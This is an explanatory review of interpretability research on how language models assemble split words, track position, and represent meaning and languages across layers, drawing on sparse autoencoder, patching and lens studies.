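In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced the process component by component in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0. They artificially split words that the tokenizer keeps whole and used the vector the model computes for the unsplit word as the target. They measured success by the cosine similarity between the split word's vector and the target at layer 30. It was 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or".

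Both splits end in "or", so any difference at that position must come from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the result moved towards "poor". A score of 0% means no effect, and 100% means that the patched run represents "poor" as well as the successful run does. The percentages below are averages over 6,409 such pairs of words. For "poor", the steps are as follows:

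1. The embedding table supplies separate vectors for "po" and "or". Copying any component's output at "or" before layer 1 has no effect, because nothing useful has arrived there from "po".
2. In layer 1, attention carries information from "po" to "or". Copying this attention output closes 53% of the gap, more than any other single component, and three heads account for most of the effect. What they write points only slightly towards the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053.
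3. The MLP in layer 1 combines this signal with the vector for "or". The evidence comes from pairs that share their first piece, such as "fo" with "lder" (which succeeds) and "fo" with "od" (which fails). There, copying the attention output closes 1% of the gap and copying the MLP output closes 53%.
4. After layer 2, the vector at "or" contains enough for the remaining layers to treat it largely as "poor". Copying the whole stream at this point closes 80% of the gap.

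As a control, Busigin and Pinter repeated the attention experiment on ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". This closed only 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure. For words split into six pieces, the 80% point comes at layer 6, and the middle pieces pass information along.

A split can also fail when the pieces look reasonable. "Advanced" works when split into "ad" and "vanced" but not into "advance" and "d". After the second split, the model continues with "raft" or "iet", as if "d" had started a new word.

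Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied the same model with other methods. They split words that have their own token, such as "cats", into pieces such as "ca" and "ts", and checked at each layer whether the last piece's vector was closer to the whole word's input embedding than to any other. For words without their own token, they inserted the last piece's vector into a prompt asking the model to repeat the word. The model repeated 64% of these words at the best layers and never repeated about 23%. A classifier trained to tell real words from shuffled pieces reached 89% accuracy at the last piece but only 61% at the second-to-last, so the result depends on having the complete word.

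| Measure | Layers in Llama 2 7B | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Last piece attends to earlier pieces more than a whole word attends to the word before it | 1–2 | Kaplan and colleagues |
| Patching closes 80% of the gap | 2 (two pieces) to 6 (six pieces) | Busigin and Pinter |
| Model can repeat the word from the last piece's vector | best at 5–7 | Kaplan and colleagues |
| Classifier separates words from shuffled pieces | 6–20, best at 13 | Kaplan and colleagues |
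| Last piece's vector is closest to the whole word's embedding | from 8, best at 15 | Kaplan and colleagues |

The measures give different depths because patching requires only that later layers can finish the word, whereas the comparison with embeddings requires the vector to resemble an input token. Signs of word assembly appear within the first third of the network on every measure, but they peak in the middle third on the last two measures.

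The two teams disagree about what the MLPs do. Kaplan and colleagues think they retrieve stored words from an internal lexicon. When they deleted the MLP outputs that pointed to the whole word, found in about 5% of layers, recovery of the word fell from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of outputs at random had little effect.

Busigin and Pinter instead scaled the output of the layer 1 MLP from zero to its normal size. Similarity to the whole word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, which they take as evidence against retrieval. But they scaled the vector after the MLP had produced it. Adding a growing fraction of a stored vector could give an equally smooth curve, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the MLP retrieves one.

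Assembly also seems to make the individual pieces harder to recover. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the current token and nearby tokens from a hidden vector. Within the first layers of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the probes could no longer accurately predict the current and preceding tokens at the last piece of a word or name, though this did not happen at other tokens. The finding that activations continue to resemble those of their last token is an average over all kinds of tokens, so it may not hold for these last pieces. But a failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is gone, because the model may have re-encoded it in a form the probe can't detect.

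Feucht and colleagues used this erasure to list the model's implicit vocabulary, by searching for sequences whose token information fades between layers 1 and 9. From 500 Wikipedia articles they recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2, 45% of them multi-token words or names. They missed nearly all the other such words and names in the articles, so erasure is not yet a reliable way to find them.

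Busigin and Pinter found both the attention step and the MLP step in all 12 models they tested, but the number of layers that word assembly takes varies between models. Models with rotary position encoding, which builds relative position into the attention calculation, closed 80% of the gap within one to five layers. Models that add a learned position vector to each token, as GPT-2 does, needed five to ten. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) found signs of word assembly in GPT-2's first attention layer by analyzing only the model's weights.

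None of these experiments on word assembly used dictionaries. Dictionaries provide indirect evidence, such as the growing number of latents that respond to pairs of tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm found four latents for parts of words among the first 25 in a layer 8 dictionary with a lookup table. Detokenization should produce latents like these, but their presence doesn't show that the model uses them to assemble words. Busigin and Pinter's results don't cover the words that need assembly most, such as rare words and names, because these have no single-token version to use as a target.

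### Parts of speech

Most of the dictionary evidence on syntax comes from dense latents, which activate on more than 10% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) classified the dense latents in Gemma Scope's residual stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. They ran the model on 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of English texts with every word labeled by part of speech, and tested which labels predicted when a latent was active.

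Single categories such as "verb" were mostly poor predictors of whether a dense latent was active. A broader category, "meaningful words", worked better, with an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers. It includes nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, but not words such as "the" and "in". For a yes-or-no predictor like this, the AUC is the average of the share of active tokens that are meaningful words and the share of inactive tokens that are not. For example, shares of 85% and 75% give an AUC of 0.8, while guessing gives 0.5.

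In layer 2, one latent activates on words with substantial meaning, and another, with a nearly opposite direction, activates on proper nouns and function words. A latent in layer 3 activates selectively on proper nouns.

This is weaker evidence for syntax than it may seem, because the word alone usually determines whether it is meaningful in this sense. For example, "the" is never a noun. A latent could reach an AUC of 0.8 by responding to a long list of tokens without representing their grammatical role. Words such as "book", which can be a noun or a verb, would be a better test. The sample is also somewhat arbitrary, because many of these latents activate on only slightly more than 10% of tokens, and Sun and colleagues attribute differences in how many such latents each early layer has to chance in training.

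### Position, and where "early means shallow" fails

To find position latents, Sun and colleagues projected the residual stream onto each dense latent's decoder direction across 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. They compared the result with the token's distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. A latent counted as a position latent if the rank correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

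Latents that track position in a sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10 of 26, roughly the first third of the network. Sentence-position and paragraph-position latents are hard to tell apart because line breaks usually follow full stops. Latents that track distance from the start of the text occur at every depth.

GPT-2's position latents have a simpler origin, because the model adds a position vector to every token before the first layer. Chughtai and Lau found that the first few positions each had their own latents and that later ones shared a latent with their neighbours. Past the 128 positions used in training, the dictionary failed, and a latent for arrows began to activate on the token "leep". Gemma 2 uses rotary encoding and adds no such vector, so its layers must compute any position information that appears in the residual stream. Dictionaries for Pythia, which also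 uses rotary encoding, don't seem to fail on longer texts.

Position latents count against the idea that early latents are shallow and later ones abstract. A paragraph latent in layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B activates at the start of real paragraphs but not at artificially inserted line breaks, so it is more than a simple punctuation detector despite being early. Latents for distance from the start of the text persist to the end of the network, even though tracking that distance requires no understanding of the text. These distance latents don't fit any of the three predictions about depth, since they don't depend on the token, its meaning or what comes next.

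The persistence of position latents may be weak evidence of what later layers compute, because information in the residual stream remains there until some layer removes it. Dictionaries trained on the output of each attention and MLP block could show whether later layers keep updating the position information. Sun and colleagues suggest that position stays in the stream because it is always relevant to prediction, for example because a model must know how far it is into a sentence to predict a full stop. If this were the reason, sentence trackers should stay prominent up to the last layer, where the model makes the prediction, but they are prominent only before layer 10.

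## Middle layers: features for meaning and context

Latents in the middle of Gemma 2 tend to have low input and output scores, so they neither follow particular tokens closely nor make particular tokens much likelier. Researchers often describe such latents as abstract, a word that can mean several things:

- The latent activates on one concept in many different wordings. A latent for backtracking, the revision of a plan after an obstacle, would activate on "The bridge is out, so we'll go back and take the coast road". It would not activate on "Wait here for the bus", although "wait" often signals backtracking.
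- The latent depends on context and not just on the token. A dictionary could have one latent for "space" in a sentence about astronauts and another for the "space" between two teeth.
- The latent stays active over a passage. In a text about a casino, Sun and colleagues found a latent in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that activates on long runs of tokens giving facts about the casino.

A latent can have one of these properties without the others. The prediction about the middle third concerns latents that respond to the same meaning in different wordings, so evidence about word senses or persistence supports it only indirectly.

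### Word senses in GPT-2

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, used 556 pairs of sentences in which a shared word has the same meaning and 556 in which it has different meanings. Each shared word is a single token for GPT-2 small, so the token alone doesn't determine the meaning. For each sentence, the team found the latent with the highest activation at the shared word. Ideally, the two sentences have the same top latent when the word's meaning is the same and different ones when it isn't.

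Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same top latent. Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that have different top latents. If 417 of the 556 different-meaning pairs have different top latents, specificity is 0.75.

Specificity rose from around the sixth of GPT-2's 12 layers onwards. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the model separates word senses gradually with depth, which fits the idea that early latents are shallow. However, they report no peak in the middle third and no decline towards the output.

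The team acknowledges that specificity alone can mislead. A dictionary that chose its top latent at random from 24,576 would choose different latents for almost every pair, giving a specificity near 1 and a recall near zero. In the team's dictionaries, L0 and reconstruction error also rose with depth, so part of the increase in specificity may come from less stable top latents. When more latents are active on a word, two sentences may be less likely to share the strongest one, whatever the word means. Recall at each layer would help to separate this effect from a real improvement in distinguishing meanings, but the team's argument about depth is based on specificity.

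The same problem affects their comparison of sites within the fourth layer. Dictionaries for the attention output had much higher specificity than those for the residual stream or the MLP output, but a lower F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of pairs with a common top latent that have the same meaning). Minegishi and colleagues take the high specificity as a sign that attention helps to separate word senses. That is plausible, since only attention can bring in context, but the low F1 score suggests that the top latents for attention often differ even when the meaning is the same.

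Different top latents don't always represent different meanings either. In the team's logit lens results, the top latent for "space" in a sentence about astronauts promotes "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", while the one for "space" meaning a gap between someone's teeth promotes "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". But the top latent for "ball" meaning a formal dance promotes "oons" and "istics", which would complete "balloons" and "ballistics". That latent seems to represent "ball" as the start of a longer word.

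These experiments used the fourth layer by default, which is at the end of the first third of the network, so some separation of senses seems to happen before the middle. The dictionaries were also trained on unusual data, the same collection of sentence pairs that the test was drawn from.

### Concepts in different wordings

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, come closer to measuring the share of latents that respond to a concept however the text expresses it. They drew 1,000 latents at random from each dictionary and showed a judge model ten strongly activating passages per latent, each from a different document. A latent passed if one semantic or functional concept accounted for at least six of the ten passages and the pattern could not be explained by a surface rule, such as one based on exact words, fixed phrases, named entities, punctuation or local syntax.

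In an ordinary dictionary, 17.2% of latents passed the test. The other 83% include latents with no recognisable pattern as well as token latents. The test also counts names as surface rules, so a latent for one politician would fail.

The team then changed what the dictionary encodes. Instead of the vector $h_t$ at each token, their Mean-Chunk dictionary encodes and reconstructs the average over a chunk of $L$ consecutive tokens, with $L$ between 32 and 512:

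$$\mu = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} h_t .$$

Averaging favours content that persists across tokens. Suppose a direction for the word "bank" has strength 10 at one token of a 100-token chunk, while a direction for finance has strength 1 at every token. The average contains 0.1 of the "bank" direction and 1 of the finance direction, so representing finance now reduces the dictionary's reconstruction error far more than representing "bank" does.

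With this change, 34.8% of latents passed. Both dictionaries had 65,536 latents and a budget of 128 active latents on average, and both were trained on the same billion tokens of text. The share of concept latents can therefore double without changing the model. Similarly, Dooms and Wilhelm's lookup table sharply reduced the share of token latents in GPT-2.

The gap was wider in a test of backtracking. Wang and colleagues selected the latent in each dictionary that best detected passages in which someone revises a plan. They then had a language model rewrite other such passages, keeping the revision but removing cue words such as "wait". The Mean-Chunk latent detected 66% of the rewritten passages. The latents from two token-level dictionaries, the ordinary one and one that encourages similar latents on neighbouring tokens, each detected under 5%.

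The rewriting favoured Mean-Chunk because it also removed words associated with the token-level latents' activations. Even so, the backtracking latents selected from the token-level dictionaries depended heavily on particular words, which is typical of early layers according to the claim about depth.

Token-level latents as a group can carry content that doesn't depend on shared words, even if few of them represent a concept individually. In one test, the team took a chunk of a document and ranked 749 candidates by how similar their latents were to that chunk's, looking for another chunk of the same document that shared very few words with it. The token-level dictionary that encourages similar latents on neighbouring tokens put the right chunk in the top five 64.1% of the time, compared with 77.0% for a chunk-level dictionary trained to predict the neighbouring chunk and 0.7% expected from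 random ranking.

### The choice of the middle layer

All these dictionaries come from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, so the percentages can't show whether concept latents are more common there than near the input or the output. Much of the best-known evidence has the same limitation. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which described a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, covered only the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, because the team expected to find interesting, abstract features there.

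A study of this kind can show that abstract latents exist in the middle layers, but not that they are more common there than at other depths, as researchers expected. If 20% of latents were abstract at every depth, a middle-layer dictionary with 65,536 latents would still contain about 13,000 abstract ones, more than enough for a long list of examples. Further studies of only the middle layers would add examples but still not compare them with other depths.

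### Latents whose content changes with the text

Sun and colleagues examined dense latents at every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They noticed that some of these latents, particularly in the middle layers, activate on long runs of consecutive tokens in a pattern that position doesn't explain.

The latents come in opposed pairs. A latent's activation can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents to represent both directions along a line in the residual stream. Their encoder vectors point in nearly opposite directions, and so do their decoder vectors. Latents 7541 and 2009 in layer 12 form such a pair. In the text about the casino, 7541 activates on facts about the casino and 2009 on the search for a buyer. In another text, 7541 activates on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference.

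An explainer model given five examples from a single text described latent 7541 in specific terms, such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet. It produced only vague descriptions, such as lists of related items, when the examples came from different texts. Sun and colleagues call such latents context-binding and suggest that each pair may work like a register, a storage slot whose content depends on the text.

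They tested the idea by steering:

1. Gemma 2 2B reads at least 400 tokens of a text. The researchers collect the phrases, at least five tokens long, on which each latent in the pair activates.
2. The model continues the text without steering.
3. The model continues it again while the researchers remove both latents' directions from the residual stream and add one back at twice its earlier activation. They repeat this step for the other latent.
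4. A judge model decides whether each continuation is closer to one latent's phrases, closer to the other's, or unclear.

The researchers counted how often the judge's verdict moved towards the amplified latent when steering changed it. If steering had no consistent effect, this would happen about half the time. It happened in 76.5% of these cases for one pair in layer 12 and 81.5% for one in layer 13.

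The result changed when the judge compared the continuations with phrases that had activated the same latents in other texts. The table shows the share of "unclear" verdicts for the 11 highest-scoring pairs in the steering test.

| Layer | Pairs | Unclear, phrases from the same text | Unclear, phrases from other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 2.8–5.1% | 71–76% |
| 13 | 3 | 2.8–3.6% | 53–74% |
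| 14 | 3 | 3.7–4.7% | 60–80% |
| 16 | 1 | 2.4% | 67% |
| 17 | 1 | 5.1% | 67% |

This is a problem for methods that give each latent one label, because a single label works only if the latent means the same thing wherever it activates. If latent 7541 represents a casino in one text and healthcare in another, no topic fits both. The passages that activate it across a corpus will look unrelated, and a researcher may conclude that it represents nothing. The latent would have a fixed role but no fixed topic, like the word "it", which refers back to whatever the text has mentioned.

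The rise in unclear verdicts doesn't prove this, and Sun and colleagues accept that the latents may instead represent a general property that is hard to name. In both texts, latent 7541 covers the background subject and latent 2009 covers something that is happening. A latent that always marked background information would have a fixed meaning, but a judge asked whether a continuation about a casino is closer to phrases about healthcare or about a press conference would probably still answer "unclear". A better test would be to propose a general meaning of this kind and check whether it predicts the latent's activity in new texts.

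All 11 pairs lie in the middle third of the model's 26 layers, a range that overlaps with the layers where input and output scores are low. Context-binding latents should score low on both, because the tokens that activate them change from text to text and the neutral prompt used for the output score provides almost no context. But they are a small group of dense latents, so they can't explain the low scores of latents chosen at random.

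### Words that the model doesn't write

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, compares depths throughout Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly without dictionaries. Its method, the Jacobian lens, corrects the logit lens for the layers it skips. The researchers calculate how a small change to the vector $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ would alter the final layer's vectors at the same position and every later one. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix $J_\ell$, and the lens is

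$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the ordinary logit lens. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the vector tends to make more likely, immediately or later in the text.

At middle depths, the list often includes words found in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" appeared at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, describes asking the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appears partway through the network, and replacing its direction with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changes the model's answers about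 the country's capital, language, continent and currency, as one would expect if the direction represented the country abstractly.

The researchers locate this content between about 38 and 92 on a scale from 0 at the first layer to 100 at the last. Below 38, the lens's scores look close to random. Within this range, the top word tends to stay the same over neighbouring positions, which is evidence that the content persists. Near the output, this persistence falls and the lens's top words switch to candidates for the next token.

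The researchers acknowledge that the lens may fail in early layers, so they also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on it. They replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries, $(1-\alpha)e_B + \alpha e_A$, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". At each layer, they measured where the resulting vector lay between the vectors for the two unmixed names. In early layers, its position shifted smoothly with $\alpha$. From about 38, it stayed near one country until $\alpha$ crossed a threshold, then switched abruptly to the other. The model's processing therefore seems to change near the start of the band.

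The band starts near the end of the first third of the network and extends through most of the last third, covering more than half the network. Like the word-sense results, it provides little evidence that abstract content declines soon after the middle.

This content is also only a small part of what the middle layers represent. Typically about 25 of the lens's word directions are active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. But removing the ten strongest at each position, over a wide range of layers, cut accuracy on multi-step reasoning to near zero, while barely affecting sentiment classification.

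The researchers also compared the word directions with the decoder directions of sparse autoencoder latents. Only a small fraction of latents aligned with the word directions, and most of the rest represented low-level syntax and bookkeeping. The comparison probably misses some abstract latents, because the standard lens has directions only for single tokens and many concepts take several tokens to name.

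## Middle layers: features shared across languages and images

Translation is a stricter test than rewording of whether a latent responds to meaning. An English paragraph and its Chinese translation share few tokens apart from numbers and punctuation, so a latent that activates on the same idea in both is unlikely to depend on particular words. Translations are also easy to obtain, so researchers can run the same test at every layer instead of only at a layer chosen in advance.

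### Measuring the overlap

A researcher runs a text and its translation through the model and records which latents activate anywhere in each. If $E$ and $F$ are the two sets of latents at one layer, the overlap is the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|E \cap F|}{|E \cup F|}.$$

Suppose an English paragraph activates 60 latents at a middle layer and its French translation activates 50, with 30 in common. Together they activate 80 different latents, so the overlap is 30/80, or 0.375. Some of that overlap comes from latents that activate on almost any paragraph regardless of meaning, such as those for commas or the start of a text. To account for these, the researcher repeats the measurement with an unrelated French paragraph. If it also activates 50 latents but shares only 10 with the English one, the overlap is 10/100, or 0.10. The difference,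 0.275, is the overlap due to shared content. At an early layer, the translation might share 14 latents with the English paragraph and the unrelated paragraph 10, giving overlaps of 0.146 and 0.10, a difference of about 0.05.

The baseline also corrects for how many latents are active. If each text activated a random share $p$ of the dictionary, the expected overlap would be about $p/(2-p)$, which is 5% when $p$ is 0.1 and 33% when $p$ is 0.5. Longer texts activate more latents at least once, and L0 can differ between layers, so the raw overlap can rise even when the texts share no meaning.

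The same caution applies to comparisons of whole hidden vectors. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026), Finnish sentences became more similar in the middle layers to both their English translations and random English sentences. They were still more similar to their translations, but this could be because translation pairs share names and other tokens.

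### How the overlap changes with depth

Researchers at Anthropic applied the overlap measure to Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model, using paragraphs on varied topics and Claude's French and Chinese translations. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than the smaller model, and the difference was especially clear for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. These pairs are better evidence of abstraction than English–French, because English and French share an alphabet and many word pieces, which can produce overlap without shared meaning. A comparison of two models is not enough to attribute the difference to size alone.

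The latents in this comparison came from a cross-layer transcoder, not from one autoencoder per layer. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained several of these. The latents $z_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ read the input of that layer's MLP and help to reconstruct the MLP's output there and at every later layer:

$$\hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{dec}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b_{dec}^{\ell'}.$$

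One latent can therefore replace a series of near-copies that separate dictionaries would learn at successive layers. Its layer number is the layer where it reads its input. Features persist in the residual stream, so dictionaries for it might give a curve that falls more slowly after the middle layers.

The Anthropic team also tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the shared latents. It gave the model a prompt asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 latents in the groups the team had identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. The team then suppressed the middle-layer antonym latents and added synonym latents taken from an English prompt. The model produced a synonym in the right language each time. The intervention needed about six times the latents' normal activation. It therefore shows that the latents can have this effect in all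 three languages, but it is weaker evidence of how much they contribute at normal strength.

Overlap also depends on how much text the model has read. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, revisited the translation data and found that overlap rose with the length of the sample. To rule out an accumulation of stray activations, they compared the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs with the last sentences, which are about equally long on average. The last sentences overlapped more, whereas in unrelated paragraphs the first sentences did. Their preliminary conclusion is that the model builds a richer representation of the content as it reads. A study of isolated sentences may therefore find less sharing than a study of paragraphs, even at the same layer of the same model.

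### Does the curve hold in other models?

Harrasse and colleagues measured how evenly each latent activates across five languages. They counted the sequences in each language that activate the latent, computed the entropy over languages in the same way as token entropy, and divided it by its maximum. A latent that activates only on Arabic scores 0, one that activates equally on two languages scores 0.43, and one that activates equally on all five scores 1. The team trained 12-layer models on mixtures containing 20% to 90% English text. In every mixture, the average score was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell towards the output. Llama 3.2 1B showed the same pattern. In a model trained without English, the average score peaked at layers 5 and 6, within the middle third.

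The team's 4-layer models had similar scores at every layer. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern requires a minimum model size, but these models also learned from much simpler text, translated children's stories. The team weighted each latent's score by how often it activates, so the curves reflect frequently active latents more than typical ones and don't quite measure the share of latents that the prediction about the middle third refers to.

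Work that doesn't use sparse autoencoders also suggests that languages share representations in the middle layers. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) tracked the hidden vectors of 5,000 parallel sentences in five languages through Llama 3 8B. Each language's vectors occupied a separate region in the early layers. These regions converged towards the middle layers and separated again near the end, though Japanese and Korean never fully merged with the others.

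Two studies that did use per-layer dictionaries found shared latents in earlier layers. *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* reports that shared multilingual features dominate the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, based on text in English, French, German, Arabic and Chinese. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* found that in Llama 3.2 1B, latents shared by 9 to 15 languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers, while those shared by 2 to 8 languages were mostly in the middle to late layers.

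The Llama result may reflect a different kind of sharing. It includes only latents that activate on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples for some language. A latent for punctuation or sentence position could meet both thresholds in every language. But it would activate on both translations and unrelated paragraphs, so it would add nothing to the overlap above the baseline. Early layers can therefore contain many language-independent latents and still share little meaning between languages. The same explanation might apply to Gemma 2 2B, where position latents are prominent in the first third. Measuring the overlap for both translations and unrelated texts with the same dictionaries would test this explanation.

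### Grammar and slang

Latents can also share more specific content than the topic of a paragraph. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for latents for number, gender, tense and other grammatical categories in 23 languages. They worked with Llama 3 8B, trained mainly on English, and Aya-23-8B, developed for all 23 languages:

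1. For each language and category, they trained a linear probe to detect the category from the model's activations, for example whether a sentence contains a plural.
2. They estimated how much each latent influences the probe's answer and kept the 32 most influential latents.
3. They compared these lists across languages, again dividing the intersection by the union.

The overlap reached about 50% for some categories, which means a pair of languages shared roughly 21 of the 32 latents. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 sampled languages with grammatical gender.

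Removing every latent on the lists of at least two languages reduced the average accuracy of the Llama probes to 61%, close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these latents reduced it to 64%, so that quarter accounts for most of the effect. The latents were also fairly specific, as the lists for different categories overlapped by only 13.9% on average. Masculine gender and singular number share more of their latents (40.6%), probably because many languages mark both with a single ending. The probes are separate classifiers that the model doesn't use, but Brinkmann and colleagues also changed number, gender and tense in the model's own translations by amplifying the shared latents.

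All of these latents come from layer 16 of 32, so the experiment can't show that sharing peaks in the middle layers. The experiment also complicates the usual division between syntax and meaning. A latent for plurals in 20 languages represents a grammatical category, but it is as independent of particular words as a latent for a topic.

For slang, the shared part is much smaller. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) ranked latents by how much more strongly they activate on slang than on literal uses and compared the top 100 in each of three languages. At layer 9, the three lists contained 250 different latents, of which 9 were on all three lists, 32 on two and 209 on only one. At layer 20, the counts were almost the same, at 10, 30 and 210. Shuffling the slang and literal labels produced an average of 0.74 latents common to all three lists, and never more than 7. The real overlap is therefore larger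 than shuffling produced, but it makes up only about 4% of the listed latents at both layers.

### Latents tied to one language

Some latents remain specific to one language. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for them in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each language, they ranked the latents in a layer by their mean activation on that language minus their mean activation on the nine others. In most languages, one latent scored far higher than the rest.

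Because every ranking has a top entry, this method yields candidates at every depth but doesn't show where they are most common. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* instead applied a fixed threshold in all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. A latent qualified if it met the density conditions described above and every other language activated it less than half as often. Only 540 of about two million latents qualified, most in the middle to late layers, and Gemma 2 showed a similar trend. These dictionaries cover the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, so the count reflects where those blocks write language-specific information. The residual stream can keep that information, which would explain why Deng and colleagues found strong candidates at every depth.

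Some of the 540 latents depend on subject matter as well as language. Two Korean latents, in layers 10 and 12, respond to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. Others may depend on the writing system. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites a finding that writing a language in Latin letters instead of its native script activates a largely different set of language-associated latents.

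Deng and colleagues separated the language of a word from the language of its context by ending Spanish sentences with French or Korean nouns. On those nouns, the Spanish context made Spanish latents more active and latents for the noun's own language less active. Both effects were larger in deeper layers. With depth, these latents seem to respond less to the language of the current token and more to the language of the surrounding text, which makes sense if later layers use them to choose the language of the next word.

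*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026), whose full title includes the answer "Everywhere", uses sentences that are identical in Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana". Each sentence follows text in one of the two languages, which establishes the language it is meant to be in. At each layer, the test compares the sentence's vector with the average vector for each language. Because the sentence is the same in both cases, any difference between its vectors must come from the preceding text.

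### What happens when researchers remove them

Deng and colleagues removed the decoder directions of a language's two top-ranked latents from the residual stream, one layer at a time. With $\hat{d}$ as a direction of length 1, the new vector is

$$x' = x - \hat{d}\,\hat{d}^{\top}x .$$

Removing a language's latents raised the next-token loss much more on text in that language than on text in other languages, and the size of the increase varied considerably between layers. In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, removing two French latents together raised the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. Removing the French latents also affected Spanish at layers 7, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15 of 26, where the second-ranked French latent was also one of the top two for Spanish. A latent around the middle of the network that looks specific to French may therefore represent something that related languages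 share.

In the Llama 3.2 1B study, researchers suppressed all of a language's latents at once. At every token, they subtracted 20% of each latent's highest recorded activation. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, rose mainly in the targeted language. Accuracy on XWinograd, a test in which the model chooses between two readings of a sentence, showed a different pattern. The table gives the results of suppressing the Japanese latents.

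| Language of the test | Accuracy without suppression | Suppressed in all layers | Suppressed in layers 3–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 60.0% | 51.7% | 61.2% |
| English | 81.3% | 51.7% | 81.2% |
| Chinese | 63.9% | 48.6% | 64.3% |

Guessing would give 50%, so suppressing the Japanese latents in all layers destroyed the model's performance in English as well as in Japanese. But suppressing the French latents in all layers had almost no effect in any language, including French. English may have suffered because the subtraction applies even where the Japanese latents are inactive, which could push the vectors outside the range that later layers normally receive. The method of Deng and colleagues avoids some of this problem because it removes only what is present along the direction. The large drops disappeared when the researchers left the first three and last two layers alone, so the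 model doesn't seem to need these latents in the middle layers to solve the task.

Harrasse and colleagues found language-specific latents mainly in early and late layers. Many of the early ones represented single tokens, while a few of the late ones were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in their language. Setting these late latents to zero and adding the equivalent latents for another language made the correct word in that language substantially more likely, although it became the model's top prediction only after further adjustments. The late latents receive information about the language from early latents and from the token embeddings. This could explain how a model processes content in a shared form in its middle layers and still answers in the right language.

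### Does the shared space lean towards English?

Most of these models learned mainly from English text, so the shared features might be English ones. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 2 while it processed other languages. According to Harrasse and colleagues' summary, the intermediate layers predicted English tokens before tokens in the target language. *LinguaMap* (2026) interprets this result and later work by Schut and colleagues (2025) as evidence that models often process other languages through internal English representations. In the strongest version of this view, a model translates its input into English, reasons in English and translates the result back.

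The logit lens can't establish this, because it expresses every vector in tokens. Suppose a direction represents largeness and contains nothing about language. If its product with the unembedding row for "large" is 3 and its product with the row for the French "grand" is 2, the lens will rank "large" first even in a French text. The English word would then be a result of the unembedding matrix, not evidence that the representation is in English. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) investigates this problem using prompts that contain no English, while keeping English among the languages the lens can detect.

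*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examined the top words that a lens produced from an audio model's middle layers for 948 clips. The clips and prompts were in English, but 38.5% of the top words were Chinese and 52.6% were English. For one music clip, the word for music appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian at once. This fits a shared concept that the lens shows as whichever tokens are closest, and is hard to explain if the model translates everything into English.

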